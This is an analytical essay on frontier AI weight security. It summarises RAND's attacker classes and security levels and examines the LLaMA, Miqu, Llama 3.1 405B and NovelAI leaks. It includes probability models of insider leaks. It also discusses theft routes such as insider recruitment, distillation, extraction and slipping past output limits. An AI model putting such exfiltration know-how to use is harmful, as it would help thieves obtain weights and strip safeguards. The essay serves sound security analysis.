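# What the public record of weight leaks can and cannot show about frontier model security

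## Model weights, classes of attacker and levels of protection

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software converts the text into numbers and uses the weights to calculate a reply. The weights are stored in ordinary computer files, so anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer.

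Some developers publish their models' weights. Others keep the weights on servers they control and sell access to the model, so customers receive answers to their prompts but never the weights. These models are called closed. The weights of a few models have spread online against their developers' wishes. As of October 2026, no government or company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a leading closed model. People cite both facts in arguments about how well AI laboratories guard their weights, often with more confidence than the facts support.

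### Why a copy is worth stealing

Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process (four tokens make about three words). At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The prices are now old, but this imbalance is the reason to steal weights. A thief also avoids having to gather training data and do the research behind the training methods. The thief still needs hardware, some machine-learning skill and the model's architecture (the arrangement of layers into which the weights fit), though RAND thought an attacker might infer the architecture from the weights.

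A copy also frees its holder from the developer's rules, as Sella Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, explained in an interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). The developer can't monitor a copy on someone else's machines as it can a hosted model, and the holder can train away the model's refusals of dangerous requests. How quickly the copy loses value depends on what the holder wants. A commercial rival gains less from it once better models appear, although Nevo thought a theft could still be worth years of progress. For someone who wants the model for one particular harmful purpose, the copy remains just as useful after a newer model appears.

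Nobody can recall weights after publication. A developer can cancel a stolen password because it works only on the developer's own servers, but a weight file works anywhere, even offline, and every copy is as good as the original. Even if the developer gets a website to take the file down, anyone who already has it can upload it again. For this reason, RAND saw no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public.

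### Leaks, thefts and two things that resemble them

A leak makes weights available to the public without the developer's permission, for example when an outside researcher with approved access posts the files on a public forum. In a covert theft, someone copies the weights and keeps both the copy and the act secret, for example when an intelligence service moves the files to its own servers. A covert theft becomes a leak if the holder later publishes the weights.

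Unauthorised use of a hosted model leaves the weights on the developer's servers. A criminal buys a stolen access key and sends prompts to the model until the developer cancels the key. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, also leaves the weights in place. A rival collects a hosted model's answers to many questions and trains its own model to give similar ones. The rival's model gains some of the same abilities but has different weights.

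News reports and official statements can blur the distinction between these events, and some of the technical literature does too. RAND set out to cover "theft, copying, or mimicry" of weights, and its catalogue of 38 attack methods includes both distillation and model extraction. In model extraction, an attacker tries to reconstruct the weights from a hosted model's responses. Unlike distillation, a successful extraction would be theft of weights in the strict sense, at least of the part that the attacker recovered.

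The capability of the stolen model also matters. A frontier model matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, and a sub-frontier model is clearly less capable than those. Because the label depends on the date, a model that was at the frontier when it was stolen may be unremarkable today.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, and sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The figures below are rough upper limits for a single operation.

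| Class | RAND's title | People | Time | Budget | What the attackers start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | 1, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | 10 experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but real access |
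| OC4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, the ability to intercept communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State-level infrastructure and access from decades of work |

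The classes describe operations, and one state can run operations of several classes. RAND estimated that the most capable states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the few operations those states care about most. "Secure against states" could therefore mean secure against OC4 or against OC5, and the budgets of those two classes differ by a factor of a hundred.

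OC3 covers two very different attackers, a ten-person criminal group with no existing access and a senior researcher at the company who has no budget. RAND grouped them because robust defence against either takes similar investment, though not the same measures. Nevo gave Rodriguez and Harris a calculation that shows how hard it can be to defend against insiders. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights in full, and the company is 98% sure that each one won't leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%. Real colleagues' choices are not independent and 98% is only an illustration, but the number of people with access clearly matters a great deal.

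RAND also scored how likely each class would be to carry out each attack method, from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%). Planting a job candidate scores 1 for the three lower classes, 3 for OC4 and 5 for OC5. Nine of the 38 methods in the table (eight, according to the accompanying text) score 1 for all three lower classes and higher for at least one of the state classes. So a laboratory could hold off criminals for years without facing some of the methods that a state would use.

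Each score applies to a single step, which may be only part of a longer attack, against a hypothetical average technology company with basic security. The scores are therefore not the chances of stealing a model.

### The five levels of protection

RAND matched the attacker classes with five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level has a definition, which describes the attacks a system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the minimum measures RAND thought a system would need.

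| Level | Definition | Some measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Can likely thwart amateur attempts (OC1) | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; outside security tests |
| SL3 | Can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats (OC3) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent security layers |
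| SL4 | Can likely thwart most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; processors that shield the weights during use; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Someone could plausibly claim that it stops most of the top-priority efforts of the most capable states (OC5) | A completely isolated network for weights outside production use; tight limits on suppliers; eight independent layers |

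The definitions are more cautious at the highest levels. An SL4 system can "likely" stop most OC4 operations, while an SL5 system could "plausibly" be claimed to stop most OC5 operations. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected developers to need help from the national security community to reach it.

The benchmarks are expert judgements, and RAND did not offer them as a standard. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about fundamentals at the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A laboratory that has put every SL4 measure in place has done what RAND, after much consultation, estimated to be necessary, but this does not establish that OC4 operations against it would fail.

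RAND has not substantially revised the framework since. A revision in June 2024 added acknowledgements, corrected formatting and made one addition to an appendix. The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) reprints the attacker classes and levels from 2024. It extends the scheme to algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how behind a model, and gives these their own levels, ISL1 to ISL5. To avoid confusion, it renames the original levels WSL1 to WSL5, with W for weights. Separately, a task force with more than 50 participants is developing a roadmap and a standard for SL5, the top level, according to the Institute for Security and Technology.

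### What a complete claim about protection contains

Even RAND's definitions of security levels give no period, and the word "most" in them covers any share above half. A checkable claim has to name a model M, an attacker class C, a period T and the probability p that attackers of class C obtain the weights if they mount an operation against M during T.

A comment under the LessWrong post *When AI 10x's AI R&D, What Do We Do* comes close. The commenter wanted "state-proof" security for very capable future AI systems and, when challenged, explained that this meant an 80 to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese effort would fail to steal the weights within two years. "Top-priority" meant one of the three cyberattacks that the state ranked highest that year. The attacker class is therefore OC5, the period is two years and p is 10 to 20%. The commenter thought this roughly corresponded to SL5,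 but RAND attached no such number to the level.

Another participant replied that fully state-proof security does not exist, and doubted that anyone could protect a file in daily use for two years against such an effort. The two could disagree about something definite because the claim included numbers.

The length of the period matters more than it may seem to. If the effort continues for ten years, and each two-year stretch carries the same independent risk of 10 to 20%, the chance of at least one theft is between 41% and 67%. The chance is the same if five laboratories each face such an effort for two years and the risks are independent. This second case may be unrealistic, because states can run only a few operations of this kind at once, but it shows that a low risk for one laboratory over two years can still make a theft somewhere in the industry probable.

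Note that p assumes an attempt. If nobody attacks a laboratory, its weights stay where they are however poor its security is.

### Two inferences from the public record

RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. People often conclude from such leaks that laboratories are insecure, without specifying an attacker, a period or a chance of failure. They also generalize from the models that leaked to every model that any laboratory holds. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how those weights got out and on whether other developers guard theirs in the same way.

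AI companies could be a long way from state-proof security even if weight leaks are a bad argument for that conclusion. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a forum post, reaches the same conclusion using RAND's SL5 as its benchmark. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* draws on cases in which determined states stole from organisations with strong reasons to protect themselves. Neither argument relies on a leaked model.

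The opposite argument is that laboratories are secure enough because no state theft is known. It at least specifies a type of attacker, but it doesn't distinguish OC4 from OC5, and nobody has stated what probability "enough" refers to. It also depends on two assumptions that its supporters rarely state. The first is that states have made serious attempts, since otherwise the laboratories' defences have not been tested. The second is that the public had a good chance of hearing about a successful theft, since otherwise the lack of reports would be much the same whether the attempts succeeded or failed.

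## The known leaks, case by case

The claim that laboratories can't keep weights secret rests on very few events. People have spread the weights of at least three language models without the developer's permission: Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, a model nicknamed Miqu from the French company Mistral in January 2024, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. An image generator also leaked from the company NovelAI in October 2022. To compare these events, an analyst needs the same facts about each one: how good the model was at the time, who had permission to hold the weights, who released them and how, whether the developer planned to release them anyway, and how the public found out.

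### LLaMA, March 2023

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). According to DeepLearning.AI's *Runaway LLaMA*, researchers at institutions, government agencies and non-governmental organisations could request a copy of the weights if they agreed to a non-commercial licence. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted Meta's promise to decide "on a case-by-case basis". Successful applicants downloaded the files to their own machines, and Meta then had little besides the licence to stop them from sharing the files.

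About a week later, a user of the anonymous message board 4chan posted a torrent of the models. People who download a torrent also send pieces of it to each other, so a developer has no central server to shut down. Tech Newsday's *Meta's LLaMA leaks* (2023) gives the poster's handle as "llamanon" and the contents as the smallest and largest models. It dates the post to a Thursday, while CyberScoop has Friday, which would be 3 March. Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, next to the Google form that Meta used for applications, supposedly to "save bandwidth".

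Meta did not deny the leak. Its spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended the policy of sharing models with researchers. The company also sent takedown requests. In one that GitHub forwarded, Meta called an upload an unauthorised distribution of its property. By then users had put copies on GitHub and on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Users also ran the models on fairly ordinary hardware. One person ran the largest on a single data-centre chip, and the programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-parameter version on a laptop. Fortune's *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

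Nobody seems to have publicly identified "llamanon". Sella Nevo of RAND told Rodriguez and Harris that, as he understood it, a single person who had the weights published them. Meta's remark about the approval process is also consistent with a leaker who lied on the application form or was a friend of an approved researcher. None of these people would have had to break into Meta's computers, and no account of the leak describes a break-in.

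It is harder to establish how strict the approval process was. Nevo said Meta gave the model to "pretty much anyone who asked nicely", and The Decoder, a news site about AI, cited numerous Reddit comments to the same effect. Both accounts are secondhand. In a US Senate (2023) letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained of "seemingly minimal protections" and asked how many researchers Meta had approved and by what criteria. That number would be more useful than any of the anecdotes, but Meta doesn't appear to have published it. At least some of the people who experimented with LLaMA that month didn't need the torrent. When The Verge asked the developer shawwn (2023) to confirm that he had downloaded the models from 4chan, he replied that he had got them from Facebook.

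Nevo also said that Meta had planned to open-source LLaMA anyway, but not at that moment. The parts of Meta's announcement that Vice quoted don't mention such a plan. Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, in July 2023, so Nevo was right about the company's direction, but this doesn't establish what Meta intended for the first LLaMA.

### Miqu, January 2024

Mistral published the weights of its smaller models and sold access to its larger ones. On or about 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a model named "miqu-1-70b" to Hugging Face, and an anonymous user posted a link on 4chan the same day. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* describes how people traced the model to Mistral. The upload page specified the same prompt format as Mistral's models, the model did surprisingly well on tests, and the machine-learning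 scientist Maxime Labonne wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". Some people suspected that Mistral had staged the leak, because the company often released models without explanation.

On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, wrote on X that the leaker was "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He described the model as an old one that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2, whose weights anyone could download, to start work quickly with a few selected customers. It had finished the main phase of training on the day it released Mistral 7B, in September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked.

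Mistral did not try to get the files removed. Mensch opened a discussion on the upload page titled "Might consider attribution". It drew more than a hundred replies, many congratulating him. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* found no sign that the company wanted the model taken down and left unclear whether it planned an official release.

The leaked copy was also worse than the original. Mensch called it "quantised", which means that Mistral or someone else had rounded the weights to save memory. Rounding usually lowers quality somewhat. Users soon made what Labonne called an unquantised version, but they had only converted the rounded numbers back to a longer format, which doesn't restore the digits lost in rounding. In the Hugging Face thread *Might consider attribution*, several people begged Mensch for the original 16-bit weights, so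 those probably hadn't leaked.

Mensch also called the copy "watermarked". A watermark is a hidden pattern, in the weights or in the text a model writes, that lets a developer recognise its own model. If Mistral had put a different pattern in each customer's copy, it could have matched the leaked file to one customer. Mensch traced the leak to a customer's employee within about three days, which fits this explanation. But Mistral had only a few early customers, so it could also have asked around, or the employee could have confessed. Mensch didn't explain how the watermark worked or whether it helped. One person in the thread asked whether the leaker had removed it by quantising the model. Another replied that Mistral had given its partners a copy that was already quantised. Neither offered evidence, although the reply agrees with Mensch's description of a version that was both quantised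 and watermarked.

Everything known about the leaker comes from Mensch. A company that had suffered a break-in might well prefer to attribute the leak to an enthusiastic customer, so his word alone shouldn't count for too much. But the rest of the evidence fits his account. One would expect a customer to have a rounded copy of an outdated model, and Mistral's relaxed reaction would be odd after a break-in.

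### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 405B for anyone to download on 23 July 2024. That day, GenAI360's newsletter *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked* reported that the model had "allegedly" leaked through Hugging Face and 4chan on 22 July. The files came to almost 820 gigabytes. NewBeeNLP's *What the Leaked Llama 3.1 405B Reveals About Meta's Newest LLM* dates the report of the leak to the early morning of 23 July, which may only reflect a different time zone. It attributes the leak to a Hugging Face repository that had been visible for a while, apparently because the owner failed to make it private in time.

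These are weak sources, and Meta does not seem to have confirmed the leak, but the reported file sizes give it some support. NewBeeNLP reported about 764 gigabytes and the newsletter almost 820, but the two figures agree if the smaller one counts in units of 2³⁰ bytes, as many computers do. At two bytes each, a common storage format, 405 billion parameters would take up 810 gigabytes, so the files were about as large as the complete model should be. A hoaxer could have padded a fake to the right size, but it would soon have been exposed because the real model was due the next day.

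If the reports are right, the model leaked about a day before Meta launched it. It isn't clear whether the careless repository owner worked at Meta or at a partner preparing for the launch.

### NovelAI, and the search for later cases

Of the three developers, only NovelAI has reported an outside break-in. The company sells a subscription service that writes stories and draws anime-style pictures. In October 2022 it announced that someone had broken into its GitHub account and other code repositories on the 6th, and that proprietary software and source code had leaked. The files that circulated as a torrent included the weights of its image generator, which NovelAI had made by training Stable Diffusion, an openly released image model, on more pictures. NovelAI sold access to this model and had announced no plan to publish it, and no outside party is known to have had permission to hold the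 weights. The announcement did not identify the intruder.

As of October 2026, no further leak of this kind from 2025 or 2026 has been confirmed. The people who gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026 are not known to have obtained its weights. A small leak that drew no press attention could easily be missing from any such list, and even expert counts go out of date. In an interview published nine days after the release of Llama 3.1 405B, Nevo spoke of two cases and didn't mention that model, perhaps because he had recorded the interview earlier. There may also be fewer leaks because developers who might once have given weights to a large circle of outsiders now often publish them outright. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek-V4-Pro among the open models of 2026.

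| | NovelAI image model (October 2022) | LLaMA (March 2023) | Miqu (January 2024) | Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing at the time | Specialised image model, not comparable with the others | Strong among models with published results, well below GPT-4 | Below GPT-4, close to Mistral's best | Level with the best or nearly so |
| Who had permission to hold the weights | NovelAI alone, as far as is known | Researchers whom Meta approved | Mistral and its early-access customers | Meta and possibly launch partners |
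| Who released them, and how | Unknown intruder took files from code repositories; torrent | "llamanon", probably with a copy from an approved researcher; torrent on 4chan | A customer's employee, according to Mensch; Hugging Face, then 4chan | Unknown; apparently a repository left public, then 4chan |
| Planned release | None announced | Yes, according to Nevo, but later | None announced | Yes, about a day later |
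| How it became known | Files appeared online; company announced a break-in | Public post; Meta did not deny it | Public post; Mensch confirmed it three days later | Public post; no known confirmation |
| Probable attacker class | OC1 or OC2, low certainty | OC1 effort with access already granted, fairly high certainty | OC1 effort with access already granted, fairly high certainty | No attack needed, low certainty |

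### Were the leaked models at the frontier?

People could dispute the judgements in the table's first and last rows. On the first, RAND in 2024 counted at least one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of "one of the most capable models of its time", citing press reports about LLaMA and Miqu. RAND didn't say which leak was the arguable one, but it was presumably Miqu, because Nevo later described LLaMA as "a frontier, or close to frontier model" and Miqu as less than Mistral's best.

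The argument for LLaMA comes from the comparisons Meta published with it. *Runaway LLaMA* counted 20 tasks, and LLaMA beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on all of them, DeepMind's Chinchilla on all but one and Google's PaLM on all but two. All three were closed models from famous laboratories, but GPT-3 dated from 2020 and the other two from the first half of 2022. The tally also overstates LLaMA's strength. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Meta's own paper reported 63.4% for LLaMA-65B, behind both Chinchilla and PaLM. OpenAI reported 70.0% on the same exam for GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and 86.4% for GPT-4.

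CyberScoop dates the leak to Friday, 3 March 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 eleven days later, on 14 March. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from many tests, LLaMA-65B scores 102 and GPT-4 scores 122, according to Epoch AI's *Llama 2-70B* page. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they scored 54% and 92%. The 20-point gap on the index is large, equal to the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and GPT-5, from August 2025.

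Whether LLaMA was "one of the most capable models of its time" depends on whether GPT-4, released eleven days after the leak, counts as a model of the same time. RAND defines a frontier model by the best models at the time of its development, and OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. On that reading, LLaMA was never at the frontier, though hardly anyone outside OpenAI and Microsoft could have known it on the day of the leak. If only models that the public could use or read about in early March count, LLaMA was a little behind the leaders, and the description is generous but defensible. Epoch AI's *LLaMA-33B* page ranks the 33-billion-parameter LLaMA second at its release, but this can't settle the question because Epoch tracks only four models from that period or earlier. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model available to the public after the leak, which is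 a different claim because the public couldn't download the closed models.

The case for Miqu depends largely on one benchmark score. TechBriefly's *Mistral Medium leak Miqu 70b and Mistral 70b* (2024) reproduced a post by a user who had run EQ-Bench, a test of how well a model understands emotions in dialogue, on his own machine. Miqu scored 83.5, higher than any other language model except GPT-4. The user added that EQ-Bench scores correlated with MMLU (0.97) and with a ranking based on human votes (0.94), so a high score should indicate high general ability.

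The correlations make that inference look stronger than it is. A correlation across many models, from very weak to very strong, can be close to 1 even if the test puts the top few in the wrong order. Miqu's result is also a reason for doubt, since this old, rounded model beat Mistral Medium, the newer model Mistral was selling. The Decoder reported more moderate results from other early tests. Miqu equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open model, in most of them, and also beat Mistral Medium in some.

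Epoch's Llama 2-70B page has no score for Miqu, but it lists 106 for Llama 2-70B, the model Mistral started from. That is 16 points below GPT-4 and 11 below Anthropic's Claude 2. To match GPT-4, Miqu would have had to gain all 16 points from Mistral's retraining, and not even the enthusiasts claimed that it had gained that much. GPT-4 was still ahead in January 2024, since it led Epoch's index for about a year from its release. "Sub-frontier" is a fair word for Miqu. RAND's "arguably" makes sense only if "one of the most capable" extends to perhaps the best ten models in the world.

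Nevo said in the summer of 2024 that Miqu was not Mistral's most capable model. By then, Mistral was selling a larger model. When Miqu leaked, Mistral's best model was Mistral Medium, and Miqu was close to it. Mistral was some way behind OpenAI at the time.

Llama 3.1 405B is the exception to the claim that only sub-frontier models have leaked. RAND could not have counted it, because its report came out before the leak. Meta called it "the first frontier-level open source AI model", and Willison (2024), in *Introducing Llama 3.1*, agreed that it was competitive with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed models that summer. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* page supports him, giving the model 128 on the index, the same as GPT-4o and two points less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and ranking it third of the 67 models tracked at its release. Epoch's figures don't support the GenAI360 newsletter's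 stronger claim that the model beat both rivals on more than 90% of benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Llama scored 51%, against 49% for GPT-4o and 54% for Claude. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, it scored 8%, against 18% for Claude.

A frontier model probably has leaked, but only about a day before its developer gave it away. Calling LLaMA "sub-frontier" is accurate if the comparison includes GPT-4 and somewhat harsh if it doesn't.

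### What kind of attacker each leak needed

Posting LLaMA took an internet connection, enough disk space and a few hours. On RAND's scale that is an amateur effort (OC1), regardless of who "llamanon" was. The same is true of Miqu if Mensch's account is correct, because the employee only had to upload files that their employer already had.

However, RAND puts insiders in OC3. An approved researcher or a customer's employee isn't an insider at Meta or Mistral in the usual sense, but has the access to the weights that makes insiders dangerous. Someone could therefore label both leaks OC3 without breaking RAND's rules, but the label would mislead most readers, who would imagine a cybercrime syndicate. It is clearer to describe the leakers as people with OC1 resources to whom the developer had given access, directly or through an intermediary. The LLaMA leaker's identity is uncertain, but this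 description would be wrong only if he or she had broken into a computer to get the weights, and there is no evidence of that.

The Llama 3.1 405B leak may not have involved an attacker. If the repository was public for a few hours, any visitor to the site could have copied it. The only evidence for this is a single article that says "apparently", and an employee or partner could equally have posted the files on purpose.

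The NovelAI intruder did have to get past some kind of defence. Break-ins to code repositories often begin with a stolen or carelessly published password, which an amateur can use, and a professional working alone for a few weeks (OC2) would have had more options. A criminal group could also have done it, but would probably have demanded a ransom or sold the files, which were released for free. OC2 is only a reasonable guess, because NovelAI's announcement did not explain how the intruder got in.

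## What a leak proves about protection

The people who posted LLaMA and Miqu probably needed only an amateur's resources, because they already had the files or knew someone who did. A leak by an amateur shows that the protection of that copy of the weights, through that channel, was below the level meant to stop amateurs. It was also too weak to stop more capable attackers, because RAND's attacker classes are cumulative. An intelligence service could have done whatever the LLaMA leaker did, for instance by getting a friendly researcher to fill in Meta's form.

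A leak alone wouldn't be enough for this conclusion. SL1 only requires that a system can "likely" thwart amateurs, and a system that stops 95% of amateur attempts is more likely than not to fail at least once in 14 independent attempts. The conclusion holds for LLaMA and Miqu because of how the weights got out. Meta and Mistral gave complete copies to outsiders, whereas the first measure in RAND's SL1 benchmark is that employees keep sensitive data on the organisation's own devices, networks and cloud accounts.

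The conclusion about the leaked copy also applies to LLaMA as a whole, because even if Meta guarded its own copy carefully, this made no difference once somebody else's copy was online. The conclusion doesn't extend to Meta's other models unless Meta shared those in the same way, and it applies even less to another company's model that outsiders can use only through a website. The LLaMA leak was about equally likely whether OpenAI guarded its weights well or badly in March 2023, because Meta was sending out files either way. The leak should therefore hardly change anyone's opinion of OpenAI's security.

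A leak through a weakness that many laboratories share would be different. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Sella Nevo called the software used to train and run models "shockingly insecure" and said that the documentation for some of it warned against using it in secure environments. If a thief had taken LLaMA through a flaw in one of these common tools, every laboratory using that tool would have had reason to worry.

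### What carries over to a closed frontier model

Developers of closed models give complete copies to few or no outsiders. Miqu is still a fair precedent for closed models installed on a customer's own machines, because whoever runs those machines may be able to copy the files. RAND lists this arrangement among the five environments in which a developer has to protect weights.

Meta and Mistral also had little reason to spend much on protection. Nevo said that Meta clearly wasn't treating LLaMA as critical to secure, and he called Mistral "pretty lax" about Miqu. The leaks show how much protection the companies chose for these models, which may be far less than they could have provided.

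A developer will guard a more valuable model better, but more capable people will try to steal it, and they can offer its guardians more. The LLaMA leaker seems to have wanted no payment, but someone with access to a leading closed model could face bribes or threats. RAND notes that a recruiter needn't admit whom he works for. A foreign agent can pose as a campaigner for openness when approaching an employee who thinks the company should be more open. So it would be wrong to assume that employees of a closed laboratory are always more reliable than the researchers on Meta's list.

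The NovelAI break-in is better evidence for pessimists than the more famous leaks, because NovelAI was selling access to its model and had announced no plan to release it. The break-in suggests that an intruder of modest skill could get into a small company's code repositories. A frontier laboratory that leaves spare copies of its weights in similar places has the same problem, however well it protects the main copy.

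File size separates the cases less than one might expect, because it is an obstacle only if the thief has to move the file past a monitor or through a slow connection. The largest LLaMA takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. RAND expected frontier models to need terabytes and thought this would make theft easier to notice or prevent. However, the reported leak of Llama 3.1 405B involved around 800 gigabytes, and RAND cites a news report that Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data.

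If a developer limits outgoing data, a model's size can make it much harder to steal. RAND suggested letting each approved researcher take out one gigabyte of results a month. A dishonest researcher would then need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, and 50 working together would need 20 months. RAND advised developers to assume that a useful copy might be only a tenth of the full size, because a thief can round the weights and perhaps leave out parts of the model. The times then fall to about eight years for one researcher and two months for 50. Some of the experts RAND consulted thought such limits were extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective. The LLaMA and Miqu leaks can't show which group is right, because neither leaker had to get past such a limit.

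The leaks are also old, and a torrent from 2023 cannot show how much laboratories have tightened security since. Miles Brundage's *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, written soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025, described companies gradually improving security, though not enough to keep out sophisticated state attackers. In mid-2024 Nevo said that hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the laboratories he thought took security most seriously. His statement is better evidence than the LLaMA leak for the claim that laboratories were insecure in 2024.

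### The arithmetic of trusted holders

If N people can copy the weights and each independently leaks them with probability q, the chance that nobody leaks is (1 − q)^N. For Nevo's 50 employees, each 98% reliable, this gives 36.4% (he said 37%). With 1,000 outside recipients who are each 99.9% reliable, each person is twenty times less likely to leak than one of Nevo's employees, but the chance that nobody leaks is almost the same, at 0.999^1,000, or 36.8%. For small q the formula is close to e^(−Nq), so the result depends almost entirely on Nq, the expected number of leakers, which is 1 in both examples.

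| People who can copy the weights | Reliability of each | Expected leakers | Chance of no leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.9% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 50 | 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 50 | 98% | 1 | 36% |
| 300 | 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 300 | 98% | 6 | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 1 | 37% |

A leak among many outside recipients is poor evidence about whether a small group inside a laboratory would leak. If Meta approved 1,000 people, a leak was more likely than not even if each person had a 99.9% chance of not leaking the weights, and 50 equally reliable employees would have a 95% chance of keeping them secret. If Meta approved only 100 people, one leaker among them suggests a reliability closer to 99%, and 50 such employees would have a 61% chance. The two senators asked Meta how many people it had approved, and that number would help a lot, although a single leak is weak evidence for any estimate.

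Outside recipients also select themselves, so someone who wants to publish the weights can apply for them. One such recipient is enough to leak the weights, even if the other 999 are honest. A spy can apply for a job at a laboratory too, but getting hired takes more work than filling in a form, and colleagues may notice worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report on employees convicted of taking data, in which people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases.

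People can work with a model without being able to copy it. RAND's SL3 benchmark would let up to 100 people run their own code on the weights with a limit on output, up to 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 make copies. The last group is closest to N in the formula. Some of RAND's experts insisted on cutting access to the low tens of people, while others found this unnecessary or unworkable.

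Nevo's 98% looks too pessimistic, at least for public leaks, if hundreds of people can copy the weights. With 300 people at 98% each, the chance of no leak is 0.2%, yet no employee of a leading laboratory is known to have posted a closed frontier model online, and people would have noticed if one had. Employees must be considerably less likely than 2% to publish the weights, unless far fewer of them could make a usable copy than Nevo's "hundreds" suggests. But his 98% also accounts for people who give in to bribery or extortion, and the public might never learn of a secret sale.

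All of these figures assume that people act independently, but colleagues read the same news, have the same managers and may hear from the same recruiter. Suppose a laboratory has a 90% chance of being calm, in which case each employee has a 0.1% chance of leaking, and a 10% chance of being in a bitter dispute, in which case each has a 19.1% chance. The average is still 2%, as in Nevo's example, but the chance that none of 50 employees leaks is now 86% instead of 36%. Such a laboratory could have a clean record for years, even though a leak would be almost certain during a dispute. If all 50 always acted alike, the chance of no leak would be 98%.

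Nevo's example has no time period either. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which models how long groups can keep a secret, gives each member a probability p of exposing it in any year. For N people, the chance of exposure within t years is 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]). This formula holds only for groups of constant size. In *Correction*, Grimes (2016) fixed the equation for groups that grow or shrink. With 50 people and p = 2%, the chance of exposure is 47% in the first year and 96% within five years.

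The term in the formula's square brackets can't exceed 1, so even a million conspirators would have a 37% chance of going a year without exposure. The formula also leaves out exposure by outsiders, who could steal the weights from any computer that holds a copy, so each added computer increases the risk. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* restates the formula and makes explicit that it is memoryless, meaning that a holder is as likely to talk in the tenth year as in the first week. But the urge to publish a model may well be strongest while it is new, and LLaMA leaked about a week after its announcement.

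### What the leaks do support

A developer that gives many people complete copies of a model's weights should expect a copy to end up online, perhaps within days. The developer can't reverse the leak, as Meta found with its takedown requests.

The leaks also show that legal terms alone won't stop a leaker. Meta's licence may have restrained most of the researchers who received LLaMA, but it took only one person ignoring it to leak the weights. An anonymous leaker also has little reason to fear a lawsuit.

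### Is it pointless to secure weights?

The telephone company AT&T had a similar experience with the source code of its operating system, Unix. In his January 2025 essay *“Securing Model Weights” considered pointless*, Alec Muffett uses this experience to argue against the whole project of the RAND report. Muffett writes about computer security and began working with Unix in 1985.

Universities needed the Unix source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored the restrictions and secretly shared the code from about 1975 until about 1995, when Linux, a free system with public source code, became a credible replacement. Unix vendors then had to compete on quality, but they started too late and most disappeared. Muffett also mentions, without detail, the failed attempts to control cryptography and the copying of music and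 films.

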